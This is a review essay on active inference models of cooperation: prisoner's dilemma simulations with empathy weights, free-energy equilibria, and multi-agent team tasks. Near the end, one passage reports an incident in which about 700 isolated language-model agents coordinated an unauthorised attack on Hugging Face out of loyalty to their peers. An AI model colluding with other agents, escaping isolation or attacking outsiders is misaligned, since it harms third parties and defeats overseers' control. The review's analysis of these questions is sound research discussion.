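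Defenders can reply that people do not count everyone equally. Constant and colleagues write that people infer what trusted and prestigious members of their own group would expect of them, as a child does when it wonders what its mother would want. A machine could likewise learn from passengers who give up their seats to frail people, and not from those who push. This is better than counting everyone equally, but it makes the machine's values depend on whom it learns from. Prestige is a poor basis for that choice, since people who uphold harmful norms often have plenty of it.

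Machines could also shift the balance of the data once they are common. Suppose people at a bus stop have lined up 900 times and crowded round the door 100 times, so the probability of a line is 0.90. If delivery robots then make 3,000 journeys and always go straight to the door, that probability falls to 0.225. Children who grew up using the stop would learn the robots' habit, and the preferences of people and machines would converge mostly because people's preferences had changed.

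### Knowing the norm without following it

If one of those robots had the woman's beliefs about the queue and her preference for catching the first bus, but no preference about protests, it would go to the door with probability 0.67 before seeing anyone queue. After seeing five people join the back, it would be 96% sure that people expect a queue, but it would still go to the door with probability 0.65. The probability drops slightly because the robot has less to learn from how the other passengers react, not out of consideration for them.

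*Decision-Making in Repeated Games* treats curiosity about other people's thoughts and intentions as a motive in its own right. Such curiosity would give the robot a reason to study the queue, but not a reason to wait its turn. It might even lead the robot to push in once or twice to see how people react.

The convergence argument relies on the word "expectation", which can mean either a forecast or a preference. *Geometric Methods for Sampling, Optimisation, Inference and Adaptive Agents* (2022) describes an agent that updates its preferences at each decision based on what it has observed. Experience can therefore change what the agent prefers next, but only in ways that its original preferences over whole sequences of events allow. A robot could store everything it knows about queues in its forecasts, but it would be motivated to follow the norm only if a designer also let that knowledge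 shape its preferences.

A designer could instead use deontic value and link the painted lane directly to joining the line. With the same 9-to-1 association as before, the robot that has seen five people queue would go to the door with probability 0.17 instead of 0.65, though it still has no preference about protests. For many everyday norms, such a link may be all that people need from a machine, and it is easier to check than a learned preference. However, anyone could make the robot queue by painting a lane.

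### Cooperating without matching minds

Some critics doubt that cooperation depends on bringing minds into agreement. *A World Unto Itself* (Vasil, Badcock and colleagues, 2020) treats human communication as active inference. On this view, people communicate because evolution has given them a prior belief that favours actions which bring their minds into line with others'. Tison and Poirier (2021), in *Active Inference and Cooperative Communication*, say this account makes the alignment of mental states the function of cooperative communication.

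Tison and Poirier reject this because it neglects that people communicate in order to do things together. They draw on ecological psychology, which studies affordances, the possibilities for action that a situation offers someone, such as sitting on a chair or pushing into a gap in a line. In their account, communication guides a joint activity by building and rearranging a shared field of affordances. When a bus driver calls "move down inside, please", the call succeeds if the passengers by the door step back so that the people on the pavement can get on, whatever the passengers think of the driver.

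*Skill-based engagement with a rich landscape of affordances* (Kiverstein and Rietveld, 2020) likewise offers skilled engagement with affordances as an alternative to thinking through other minds. *Enactive-Dynamic Social Cognition and Active Inference* goes further and finds a contradiction in the original theory, because Veissière and his co-authors combine enactivism, which holds that understanding other people does not come down to attributing mental states to them, with a theory of mind that says it does. This dispute is about humans. Designers give an active inference machine an explicit generative model, so it can represent people's expectations even if enactivists are right about how humans understand each other.

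The ecological view of human–machine cooperation requires less than the convergence argument, but it also guarantees less. A removal man and a sofa's owner can carry the sofa downstairs by calling "left a bit" and "stop", even though the removal man wants to finish by noon and the owner wants no scratches. While both are holding the sofa, each limits what the other can do. Once the owner leaves to answer the phone, whether the sofa gets scratched depends on what the removal man cares about.

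## The prisoner's dilemma: does predicting a partner produce cooperation?

The removal man and the sofa's owner have to work together while they carry the sofa, because neither can carry it alone. The prisoner's dilemma describes a harder situation, in which each person does better by letting the other down. Suppose two farmers share a drainage ditch, and each decides separately whether to spend Saturday clearing it (cooperating) or stay at home (defecting).

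| | The neighbour clears | The neighbour stays at home |
|---|---|---|
| **You clear** | 3 points each | 0 for you, 5 for the neighbour |
| **You stay at home** | 5 for you, 0 for the neighbour | 1 point each |

Staying at home earns you 5 points instead of 3 if the neighbour clears the ditch, and 1 instead of 0 if he doesn't. Two farmers who each count only their own points therefore both stay at home and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this outcome a Nash equilibrium because neither player can do better by changing only his own choice. Predicting the neighbour correctly doesn't help, because staying at home is the better reply to either of his moves.

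Repeating the game can change this, because if a farmer stays at home this week, his neighbour may do the same next week. Active inference agents played the repeated game in two studies. Selfish agents learned to cooperate in one study but never did in the other, however well they modelled their partners.

### Two learners that are copies of each other

*An analytical model of active inference in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Demekas, Heins and Klein, 2023) uses payoffs of 3, 1, 4 and 2 instead of 3, 0, 5 and 1, which keeps their ranking the same. The payoffs enter the agents' preferences, C, as logarithms. Each agent sees the result of the last round and learns B, which here is the probability of each result given the previous result and the agent's own move. It has no separate model of its partner. It looks one round ahead and picks the move with the lower expected free energy, which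 in this game favours moves with high expected payoffs and uncertain outcomes.

At first, each agent thinks its partner is equally likely to cooperate or defect. Defecting then has an expected payoff of 3 and cooperating only 2, so both defect. Each round of mutual defection makes an agent less hopeful of catching its partner cooperating. If η is the learning rate, the probability it gives to this after t rounds is

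y = 0.5 / (1 + ηt)

With η at 0.3, y falls to 0.135 after nine rounds, and the two moves compare as follows:

| Move | Expected payoff | Entropy of the outcome | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | 2.27 | 0.40 | 2.67 |
| Cooperate | 2.00 | 0.69 | 2.69 |

Both agents now try cooperating in the same round. They then alternate between cooperating and defecting, because neither has yet learned what happens if it defects after mutual cooperation. Once they learn that this also ends in mutual defection, they cooperate in every remaining round.

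The table shows that defecting still has the higher expected payoff when the agents switch. It always would, because its expected payoff is 2 + 2y, which never quite falls to the 2 expected from cooperating. The agents try cooperation only because its outcome is more uncertain. An agent that had the same beliefs but maximised expected payoff would keep defecting. Minimising free energy therefore does contribute to cooperation here, but this depends on the payoffs. With payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, untried cooperation has an expected payoff of 1.5, so even an agent that maximised expected payoff would try it after about ten rounds. Demekas and colleagues also found that steeper rewards delay cooperation, as one would expect if the entropy term causes the switch.

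For identical agents, the learning rate affects only the timing, and doubling it halves the wait. (The paper's formula puts lasting cooperation at 1.5 times the round of the first switch, though the equations behind it imply three times.)

The agents cooperate because they are copies of each other. Both always choose the move that scores best, so they always make the same move and never see a round in which one cooperates and the other defects. Each therefore learns that cooperating leads to 3 points and defecting to 2, even though its move doesn't affect its partner's move in that round.

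Demekas and colleagues then stopped one trained agent from learning further and paired it with a partner that moved at random. The agent cooperated whenever both players had made the same move in the previous round and defected otherwise, a strategy called Pavlov or "win-stay, lose-shift". However, it had never encountered a round with different moves during training, so its defection after such rounds came from its original beliefs rather than from anything it had learned about partners.

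When two agents learn at different rates, the faster learner tries cooperation first, while its partner is still defecting. The faster learner gets the worst payoff and becomes less willing to try again, while its partner gets the best payoff and becomes more willing to defect. They can still settle into cooperation if both later happen to try it in the same round; otherwise, they defect permanently. Similar learning rates generally make cooperation more likely, though the pattern is irregular. Adding some randomness to the agents' choices lets more pairs escape mutual defection. A person and a machine are unlikely to learn at the same rate, let alone be copies of each other, so this route to cooperation probably matters little for alignment.

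### Giving weight to the partner's payoff

Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, separate predicting a partner from caring about it. Their agents use the payoffs from the farmers' table and score each possible move by the rule

G_social = (1 − λ) G_self + λ G_other

G_self is the negative of the payoff the agent expects for itself, and G_other is the negative of the payoff it expects for its partner. The empathy weight, λ, runs from 0 to 1. At 0 the agent counts only its own payoff, at 0.5 it counts both equally, and at 1 it counts only its partner's.

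The rule determines how large λ must be for cooperation to score better in a single round. Let p be the probability that the partner cooperates. By cooperating instead of defecting, the agent gives up 2 points if the partner cooperates and 1 point if the partner defects, or 1 + p on average. The partner gains 3 points or 4 points respectively, or 4 − p on average. Cooperating is therefore better when

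λ(4 − p) > (1 − λ)(1 + p), which simplifies to λ > (1 + p)/5

The threshold is 0.4 against a partner who is certain to cooperate and 0.2 against one who is certain to defect.

An agent needs less empathy to cooperate with a defector than with a cooperator, because cooperating with a defector lowers the agent's own payoff less and raises its partner's payoff more. With λ at 0.3, the agent should therefore cooperate with partners who defect and defect against partners who cooperate. Below 0.2 it should always defect, and above 0.4 it should always cooperate. So if the agent looks only one round ahead, no value of λ makes it cooperate only with partners who cooperate.

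Empathy also can't produce cooperation unless some joint gain is possible. At the gate, the rice robot and the sheep robot have opposite goals, so the same rule multiplies the difference between a robot's two scores by 1 − 2λ. When λ is 0.5, each robot is indifferent between the buttons. When λ is 0.7, each would press the button that serves the other's goal, so they would still work against each other.

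### How the agents predict their partners

Albarracin and colleagues give their agents a theory-of-mind module that estimates p. The simpler, static version assumes the partner is selfish. It uses the agent's past rate of cooperation to calculate the partner's expected payoff from each move, then converts the payoffs into probabilities with a softmax. Defecting always earns the partner at least 1 point more than cooperating, so with a precision of 4, the estimated probability that the partner cooperates never exceeds 0.02.

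The learning version keeps many guesses about the partner and reweights them after every round. Each guess contains four numbers: a general bias towards cooperation, α; a measure of how strongly the partner returns what the agent does, ρ; a precision, β; and the partner's own empathy weight, λ_j. A guess gives the partner's probability of cooperating as 1/(1 + e^−x), where

x = β(α + ρf + 5λ_j − p_agent − 1)

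Here f is 1 if the agent cooperated in the previous round and −1 if it defected, and p_agent is the partner's estimate of the probability that the agent will cooperate. The last three terms repeat the one-round threshold from the partner's side.

Suppose an agent has only two guesses about its partner, one with λ_j at 0.5 and the other with λ_j at 0. Both have α at 0, ρ at 0.5 and β at 1. The agent has just cooperated and seems certain to do so again. The partner should then cooperate with probability 0.73 under the first guess and 0.18 under the second. When the partner does cooperate, the weight on the first guess rises from 0.50 to 0.80. The agent blends predictions from its guesses with the static prediction and relies on the guesses more when they agree. It also scores moves partly by how much they should reveal about λ_j.

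### Where cooperation begins

In the main experiment, pairs of agents played 100 rounds, looking one round ahead, and Albarracin and colleagues averaged the results over 20 runs. When both agents had the same λ, the share of rounds in which both cooperated was as follows:

| λ of both agents | With learning | Without learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.195 | 0.015 |
| 0.4 | 0.530 | 0.285 |
| 0.5 | 0.829 | 0.829 |
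| 0.7 | 0.991 | 0.997 |

The results without learning are consistent with a threshold of λ = 0.4 for a partner who is expected to cooperate. The agents choose by softmax, so at the threshold each cooperates about half the time and both cooperate in about a quarter of the rounds. With precision at 4, mutual cooperation should reach one half when λ is about 0.44. Under the paper's own approximation, the agents are indifferent at λ = 0.420, and mutual cooperation rises most steeply at 0.451. The indifference point is slightly above 0.4 because the approximation assumes that the partner is more likely to cooperate if the agent defects (0.998) than if it cooperates (0.881).

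Other experiments put the boundary much lower. When the partner's weight was fixed at 0.7 and learning was off, an agent with λ at only 0.20 achieved mutual cooperation in 49% of rounds. Yet a later experiment with the same partner weight, also without learning, reports just 1.8%. The one-round formula reproduces both results if the agents expected different things from their partners:

| Agent's λ | Formula, expecting defection | First experiment | Formula, expecting cooperation | Later experiment |
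|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.491 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.727 | 0.05 | not reported |
| 0.30 | 0.88 | not reported | 0.12 | 0.117 |
| 0.40 | 0.98 | not reported | 0.50 | 0.469 |

Albarracin and colleagues say the boundary depends on how the two agents' weights vary together, but the weights vary in the same way in both experiments. The two runs probably used different versions of the static prediction. Judging from the numbers, the low boundary also seems to result from a wrong prediction. A partner with a weight of 0.7 nearly always cooperates, and the agent cooperates with it at 0.25 only because it wrongly expects defection. With a correct prediction, it would have cooperated about 5% of the time.

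### Prediction without concern

Albarracin and colleagues test prediction and concern separately by comparing three kinds of agent over 100 rounds and 25 runs. The selfish agent has λ = 0 and does not learn about its partner. The predicting agent also has λ = 0 but uses the full learning module. The empathic agent uses the same module with λ = 0.6.

| Pair | Both cooperate | Both defect |
|---|---|---|
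| Two selfish agents | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Two predicting agents | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| Two empathic agents | 0.95 | 0.00 |

Better prediction at λ = 0 produced no cooperation, but a large enough λ did. At λ = 0, cooperating scores 1 + p points less than defecting. This gap is between 1 and 2 points for every possible p, so no prediction can make cooperating score higher. A confident prediction that the partner will cooperate makes defecting more attractive. For agents that look only one round ahead, the result therefore follows almost entirely from the rules of the game, and the simulation mostly illustrates it.

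Learning did help agents that already had some concern for their partners. When the partner's weight was 0.7, learning raised mutual cooperation from 46.9% to 52.8% for an agent with a λ of 0.4, but only from 1.8% to 2.2% for an agent with a λ of 0.2.

The paper also tests negative weights. An agent that weighted its own payoff by 0.6 and its partner's by −0.4 valued its partner's losses, and two such agents defected in every round. Two purely selfish agents defected in 99.9% of rounds, so this game cannot distinguish spite from indifference. With the signs reversed, each agent valued its own losses and its partner's gains. Both then cooperated in every round, so each earned 3 points per round even though it preferred to lose points.

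### The cost of unequal empathy

An empathic agent does badly with a partner that doesn't share its concern. When an agent with λ = 0.6 met a selfish one, it cooperated and earned about 5 points less per round than its partner, which defected. The predicting agent exploited it in the same way. In pairs with different weights, the less empathic agent earned more, and its advantage generally grew with the difference in weights.

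The empathic agent loses even though it predicts its partner's moves. In a separate test against a partner that always defected, it predicted the defections almost perfectly and still earned nothing in 100 rounds. Albarracin and colleagues write that the agent "forecasts its exploiter accurately and cooperates with it anyway." It does so because its own scoring values cooperating with a defector at 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 5, or 3 points, and defecting at only 1.

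The same inflexibility explains why pairs with high weights quickly return to cooperation after an occasional defection. The paper compares this to apology and forgiveness, but the comparison doesn't fit an agent with λ at 0.7, which would cooperate in the next round whatever it believed about its partner.

The owner of a household robot might be happy for it to put her interests ahead of its own, but less happy if it did the same for a salesman's software and gave up her money. Albarracin and colleagues suggest letting λ fall when a partner exploits the agent and rise when a partner cooperates. They do not test this in the paper, and they caution that a rule for adjusting concern would not by itself make an agent kind. Such a rule would also make the robot's kindness depend on how well it judges people. It could, for example, mistake a customer who missed a payment because she was in hospital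 for one who never meant to pay.

### Looking more than one round ahead

Albarracin and colleagues let one agent in each pair plan two or three moves ahead. When both agents had a λ of 0.4, planning three moves ahead lowered mutual cooperation from 0.529 to 0.461. When λ was 0.5 or higher, it made almost no difference. These agents hardly respond to their partner's last move, so cooperating now does little to make a partner cooperate later.

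Tit-for-tat, by contrast, cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Against tit-for-tat, an agent with λ at 0.3 cooperated in 47% of rounds when it looked one round ahead and 95% when it looked two rounds ahead, and its average payoff rose from 2.37 to 2.93. The 47% is close to what the thresholds imply. When looking one round ahead, the agent defects if it expects cooperation and cooperates if it expects defection, so it changes its move most of the time against a partner that copies it.

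A completely selfish agent should cooperate with tit-for-tat too, if it predicts the strategy correctly and looks two rounds ahead. Suppose tit-for-tat is about to cooperate. The agent's options are:

| Plan for two rounds | Payoff now | Payoff next round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, then cooperate | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Cooperate, then defect | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Defect, then cooperate | 5 | 0 | 5 |
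| Defect, then defect | 5 | 1 | 6 |

The best two-round plan is to cooperate first and defect second. When the next round arrives, the agent makes a new two-round plan, which again starts with cooperation. It could keep cooperating as long as there was another round to plan for. The comparison at λ = 0 did not show this because all its agents planned only one round ahead, and the tests of longer planning against tit-for-tat used λ = 0.3.

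Prediction can produce cooperation without concern for the partner when the partner rewards cooperation and punishes defection, and the agent plans far enough ahead for those responses to affect its choice. Albarracin and colleagues accept that patient self-interest may explain some of the cooperation they attribute to λ, especially where agents have reputations to protect. However, this kind of cooperation lasts only while the partner can retaliate.

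### What the empathy weight leaves open

The researchers set λ by hand and keep it fixed during each game, so the experiments show what concern for others does but not how an agent could come to have it. They also give the agent its partner's payoffs from the start, whereas a machine working with people would have to infer their preferences. In a task where everyone wants the same result, λ would matter much less.

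The thresholds also assume that a point is worth the same to both players. Doubling the partner's payoffs would lower the threshold from 0.40 to 0.25 when the partner is certain to cooperate. The farmers could measure payoffs in hours of work saved, but a machine and a person may have no common unit. The same λ could then make a machine generous or selfish, depending on how its designer scaled the payoffs.

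The experiments are less closely tied to active inference than the paper's title suggests. The agents have preference vectors, C, but these do not determine their moves in the experiments. The code takes expected payoffs directly from the payoff matrix, blends them using λ, and adds a term for information when learning is on. It leaves out the entropy term that led Demekas's agents to try cooperation. Albarracin and colleagues acknowledge that any design that separates predicting a partner from valuing its outcomes should give the same result. The advantage they claim for active inference is a common scale on which an agent can trade off its own payoff, its partner's payoff and information.

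### Free-energy equilibria

A more general way to ask whether free energy favours cooperation is to look for the points at which a group of such agents would settle. Hyland, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024), in *Free-Energy Equilibria*, propose a definition, which Hyland (2026), in *A Computational Perspective on Incentives in Multi-Agent Systems*, his Oxford doctoral thesis, develops further. In the thesis, each agent minimises a score that, for a game like this one, comes to

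−β × (expected payoff) + KL[chosen policy ‖ habitual policy] + a constant

The KL term penalizes departures from habit, and β sets how much payoff matters relative to that penalty. A set of policies is a free-energy equilibrium if no agent can lower its score by changing only its own policy. This is the definition of a Nash equilibrium with the score in place of the payoff.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how the two are related. If both players have the same habits, each player's probability of cooperating, x, at a free-energy equilibrium of the one-round game satisfies

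x = 1/(1 + e^−z), where z = ln(h/(1 − h)) − β(1 + x)

and h is the probability with which they cooperate out of habit. Solving this for a few values gives:

| Habitual probability of cooperating | β = 1 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.10 |

As β grows, cooperation in both rows approaches zero, the Nash equilibrium. The players cooperate only to the extent that they are used to doing so and find it hard to change. Players who habitually defected would cooperate even less.

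Hyland also defines a version in which an outside source, such as a mediator, coordinates the players' policies, and each player decides whether to follow it before hearing what it recommends. This can help drivers at a crossroads, where each wants to go when the other stops. It doesn't help selfish players in the one-round prisoner's dilemma when β is large, because any player the mediator might tell to cooperate would do better by always defecting. Playing a known number of rounds doesn't help them either, because they have no reason to cooperate in the last round, so they have none in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

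The definition doesn't favour cooperation, but an agent's preferences can, because Hyland's framework allows them to cover what other agents do and observe. If we put the empathy rule into the payoffs, with λ above 0.4 and β large, mutual cooperation becomes the equilibrium. But the framework equally allows agents to prefer harming or controlling others.

Hyland and colleagues propose to study cooperation by comparing these equilibria with joint minimisation, in which the agents lower a shared free energy. The two farmers would get 3 points each if they chose jointly, but they end up with 1 each when they choose separately. *Coalition Free Energy and Adaptive Precision in Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2026) similarly defines a free energy for a whole system, which is lowest when more valuable coalitions are more probable. But a low free energy for the group does not give an individual member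 a reason to contribute to it. Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré (2025) simulated games with several Nash equilibria in *Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions* and found that active inference agents do not necessarily minimise the group's expected free energy.

Agents may also settle into an equilibrium worse than mutual defection. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* (2025) warns of equilibria in which a few agents control the others to their detriment. It calls for research into what makes some equilibria better for society and how changes in incentives could lead people towards them.

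A village council could fine a farmer 2.5 points for staying at home. Clearing the ditch would then earn a selfish farmer 3 points instead of 2.5 if his neighbour helped, and 0 instead of −1.5 if his neighbour did not. Both farmers would clear it even if neither cared about the other, and neither could profit by exploiting the other's kindness. But the council would have to know who stayed at home and be able to collect the fine.

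## Team tasks: cooperation when goals are given

The farmers needed a fine because each did better by staying at home. Many jobs involve no such conflict. Two people carrying a table through a doorway both want it on the other side, and they only have to avoid pushing against each other. Active inference agents can do well at tasks like this, but in the three sets of simulations below, the researchers decided beforehand how the agents' goals would fit together.

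### Two foragers on a ring

In *An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence* (*Entropy*, 2021), Kaufmann, Gupta and Taylor asked which abilities allow a group to achieve more than its members could separately. They simulated two agents on a ring of 60 cells. At each step, an agent moves one cell or stays. Neither agent knows its own position, but each has a chemical sensor that fires more often near one point on the ring. At that point, the strong agent's sensor fires with probability 0.99 and the weak agent's with probability 0.05.

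Each agent's goal is to reach either of two targets, one shared by both agents and one of its own. Kaufmann and colleagues compared four versions of the agents, adding two abilities separately and then together.

The first ability is theory of mind, which here means using the partner's movements as evidence about one's own position. An agent can see how far away its partner is and which way it last moved, and it knows its partner's targets. If the partner has stopped moving, it has probably reached a target, and the agent can work out its own position from there. A parameter called alterity, α, sets how much this evidence counts. If q is the probability that the partner's behaviour gives to a cell, the agent uses

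αq + (1 − α)/60

In the versions with theory of mind, α is 0.2 for the weak agent; it is always 0 for the strong agent. If its partner's behaviour pointed to one cell with certainty, the weak agent would give that cell a probability of 0.213 and every other cell 0.013, a ratio of 16 to 1. Even a low α therefore lets the weak agent learn a lot from a partner that knows where it is.

The second ability is goal alignment, which changes what the agents want:

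desire = shared desire + (1 − γ) × private desire

When γ is 0, both targets count fully. When γ is 1, the agent no longer wants to reach its private target.

The researchers ran each version 180 times, three times from each starting cell.

| Version | The weak agent | Targets that the agents pursued | Group performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither ability | Slow and inaccurate | Shared and private about equally | Lowest, with theory of mind alone |
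| Theory of mind | Faster | Shared and private about equally | No apparent improvement |
| Goal alignment | Slower than with theory of mind | Mostly shared | Better |
| Both | Clearly better | Shared | Best |

To measure group performance, Kaufmann and colleagues imagine many copies of the pair, each on its own ring. They treat the positions of all the agents as the belief of one large system and compare that belief with a distribution that peaks at the shared target, which is the system's goal. The group's free energy is the KL divergence between the two. The pairs never interact, and the researchers leave the large system's actions undefined, so the "group" is a way of adding up separate pairs.

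A simplified version of this measure shows why goal alignment improves it. Suppose the system's distribution assigns probability 0.9 to the shared target and 0.1 to everywhere else. If half the agents go to the shared target and half to their private targets, the group's free energy is 0.51 nats. If 95% go to the shared target, it falls to 0.02 nats. The agents don't have to get better at navigating for this to happen, because a successful trip to a private target counts as a failure.

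### Who aligned the goals

In their abstract, Kaufmann and colleagues claim that alignment "emerges endogenously from the dynamics of interacting AIF (active inference formulation) agents themselves". They contrast this with models in which a designer imposes incentives or instructions. In their methods, however, they say the shared goals are "assigned exogenously" for simplicity. They aligned the agents' goals by setting γ to 1 for both agents before each run.

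In this setting, the simulated agents already knew which target they shared, and the researchers made it their only goal by removing the other. The researchers compare this to partners who explore each other's targets and agree to pursue the common one, but the agents did not explore or agree on anything.

The agents' beliefs and movements develop during the simulation, but their goals are given. In one run with both abilities, the strong agent worked out where it was by about step 25 to 50. The weak agent wandered until about step 150, when it began to make sense of its partner's behaviour, and then moved to the target by a path nobody had programmed. The abstract's claim is reasonable if "alignment" means that the two agents end up in the same place when both already have it as their goal, but wrong if it means that they come to share a goal.

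The version with only theory of mind is the most relevant to AI alignment. The weak agent understood its partner better and reached its targets faster, but neither agent became more likely to choose the shared target. As in the prisoner's dilemma, understanding a partner helped an agent pursue the goals it already had.

Kaufmann and colleagues expect shared goals to emerge over a longer period, perhaps because selection would favour a higher γ, but they leave this to future work. If selection did raise γ, it would be because agents with a high γ scored better on the group's measure. Someone would still have to choose that measure, or some feature of the environment would have to determine it.

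They also conclude that theory of mind helps only at the right level, since an agent with too much of it might follow a partner that is lost. This is plausible, but their results don't establish it. They found a similar pattern with α at 0.2 and 0.5. An analysis of 1,356 human groups better supports the general value of understanding others. Social perceptiveness strongly predicted how well a group did on a test of collective intelligence, in which the experimenters set the task.

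### Working out a joint goal

Maisto, Donnarumma and Pezzulo (2022), in *Interactive inference*, let their agents work out the goal for themselves. Two agents start on opposite sides of a 21-location maze with a red button and a blue button, and they succeed if they both go to the same button. Each agent has a belief about whether the joint goal is for both to press red, both to press blue, or each to press a different button. It watches its partner and assumes the partner takes an efficient route.

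In the first simulation, both agents began by giving "both red" and "both blue" a probability of 0.5 each. They made mistakes in the early trials. Then one agent happened to move towards red, the other became more confident that red was the goal, and they settled on it. Over 100 runs, success became nearly perfect within 15 trials. Maisto and colleagues also ran a control in which the agents could not infer anything about the goal from each other's positions. These agents still learned from wins and losses but kept switching between the buttons and succeeded much less often.

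In the second simulation, one agent is a leader that knows the goal is the red button. It can take a three-move route through the central corridor, which looks the same for either button until the last move. It can also take a five-move route around the edge, which makes sense only if it is heading for red. Suppose the follower thinks a leader going to red is nine times as likely to start on the outer route as one going to blue. Seeing that first step raises the follower's belief in red from 0.50 to 0.90, whereas seeing a step into the corridor leaves it at 0.50.

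The leader mostly took the longer route at first, but by about the tenth trial, when the follower had become more certain, it was more likely to take the shorter one. This behaviour follows from expected free energy, G. The leader begins unsure whether its partner will press red or blue, and it can reduce that uncertainty by making its intention obvious. When Maisto and colleagues removed the information term from G, the leader signalled less and the pair took longer to succeed. People would benefit from robots with this skill. For example, a porter in a hospital corridor could get out of the way sooner if a delivery robot showed early which way it would turn.

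Maisto and colleagues conclude that agents with shared representations would act socially without special incentives "beyond joint action optimization". But that exception includes the most important incentive, a reason to succeed together, which the modellers gave both agents before either moved. The agents' preferences, C, favour pressing the same button, and the leader's also require the button to be red.

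Even so, these agents come closer to acquiring a common goal than the sentinels that invented a language, because they converge on which button to press. They converge easily because the follower has no colour preference. A follower that strongly preferred blue could interpret the leader's signal perfectly and learn only that they disagreed. Maisto and colleagues leave competitive and mixed tasks to future research.

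### Coordinating without a common model

Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025), five researchers at VERSES, wanted to drop the assumption that agents have the same goals and the same generative model. In *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, they point out that Maisto's agents share a goal, and that the modellers tailored the agents' generative model so that a partner's location would carry information about that goal. They also wanted to avoid the explicit exchange of beliefs or evidence that the sentinels and the search agents relied on.

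Their agent keeps its own beliefs about itself and the world separate from its beliefs about its partner, including what the partner believes about the world. It can therefore represent a partner that is wrong. If it has seen that a tree is bare, it can still predict that its partner will go there to look for apples. It plans as follows:

1. It predicts what its partner will do, given the partner's beliefs and goals.
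2. For each of those actions, it updates its own picture of the world and scores the moves it could make in reply.
3. It predicts what both agents would then observe and believe.
4. It repeats this for later moves, then chooses its first move by averaging over what its partner might do.

Pitliya and colleagues tested this agent on two tasks, both on a three-by-three grid. In the first, a red agent and a purple agent start at opposite corners and must swap places. The shortest route is two diagonal moves through the centre, but if both agents enter the same cell, they get stuck permanently. Each agent prefers to reach the opposite corner, and its preferences include no separate penalty for collisions.

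In the comparison condition, neither agent has theory of mind. Each can see the other but assumes the other is equally likely to make any valid move. Both head for the centre and get stuck. In the other condition, only the red agent has theory of mind. It predicts the purple agent will go through the centre, so it takes a longer route around the edge, and both reach their corners.

In the second task, two agents look for apples in an orchard. Both know of one apple in a corner and are equally far from it, but they don't know what the other cells contain. Only one agent can eat each apple, and if both reach it at the same time, chance decides which one does. Without theory of mind, both go to the known apple and one gets nothing. With theory of mind, the red agent expects the purple agent to go there, so it explores another cell and finds another apple.

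These results count against the idea that agents must share a model to coordinate. The two agents exchange no messages, and the purple agent doesn't know that the red one is planning around it. The red agent needs a good model of its partner, but it doesn't need to share its partner's model. Similarly, a parent who thinks about roads differently from a toddler can still predict that the toddler will run after a ball.

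But the evidence is limited. Pitliya and colleagues illustrate the two conditions in each task but give no averages over repeated runs. The agents live on the same grid under the same rules, and in the apple task they begin with the same knowledge, so the experiments don't test a partner that sees the world very differently. They also don't test two agents that both have theory of mind. If each assumed that the other would go for the known apple, both might leave it uneaten. The computation needed for planning also grows exponentially with the number of agents, so a shared model could still be useful in a large network even if two agents don't need one.

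### Whose goals the red agent serves

The red agent uses the purple agent's preferences only to predict purple's moves. It scores the results by its own preferences, C, and by what it would learn. Its empathy weight, λ, is zero in the terms Albarracin and colleagues used for the prisoner's dilemma.

A selfish agent would leave the known apple alone when exploring gives it a better chance of getting one. Suppose the red agent thinks an unexplored cell has an apple with probability 0.5, and that an empty cell will grow one before the agent arrives with probability 0.25. Its chance of finding an apple there is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25, or 0.625. If it goes for the known apple, it has to win a draw against the purple agent, so its chance is only 0.5. It therefore explores, which happens to benefit the purple agent too.

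If the red agent were one step closer to the known apple, its chance of getting there first would be 1 instead of 0.625, and it would take the apple that the purple agent was walking towards. It would understand the purple agent just as well as before. Pitliya and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only tasks in which the agents' goals are somewhat complementary, and call for tests with conflicting goals.

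### Cooperation inside a group and outside it

A team can benefit all its members and still harm someone outside it. Suppose an orchard has two trees with one apple each, and two robots and a child each want an apple. If both robots go to the same tree, one robot gets an apple and the child can take the other. If the robots learn to coordinate, they take both apples and the child gets none. Better teamwork has only moved an apple from the child to a robot, but it would count as a success if we measured only the robots' performance.

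Kaufmann and colleagues mention that novice basketball players attend more to their teammates, while experts attend more to the task around them. A good basketball team cooperates closely in order to beat another team.

Similarity may affect which agents an agent treats as teammates. Kaufmann and colleagues describe alterity as an agent's tendency to see another "as an agent like itself". Machines of the same kind would often be right to see each other this way, but less often right to see people this way. They might therefore coordinate more easily among themselves than with the people they work for.

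In July 2026, many similar AI agents did coordinate against an outsider. OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of agents built on language models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another began to communicate. About 700 of them took part in an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their assigned tasks, but they expected it to help the group and tended to help their "peers". Some risked failing their own tests to get information for the others. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes one agent's reasoning: "We should obey collective". The investigators had too much material to read themselves and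 delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, so some details may be wrong. The case does not test active inference, because these were language-model agents, but it shows that agents can cooperate closely, even at some risk to themselves, without extending that cooperation to outsiders.

A designer could give the robots in the orchard some concern for the child. If an apple is worth the same to everyone, the empathy rule would make a robot leave the second apple once its λ towards the child exceeded 0.5. The designer would have to apply the rule to everyone the robots might affect, including people who never deal with them directly, and the robots would have to know what those people wanted. Pitliya's red agent knew the purple agent's goals only because the researchers had supplied them.

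## Agents that learn what people prefer

Unlike the red agent in the orchard, a robot in someone's home would have to find out for itself what that person wants. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) proposes a machine that learns a model of the world that includes other people's models of the world. Those models contain people's preferences, so the machine could work out what people want and act to bring it about. According to the white paper, shared goals would emerge from shared models, whereas in this proposal a designer makes the machine act on other people's preferences.

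### Learning what the world contains

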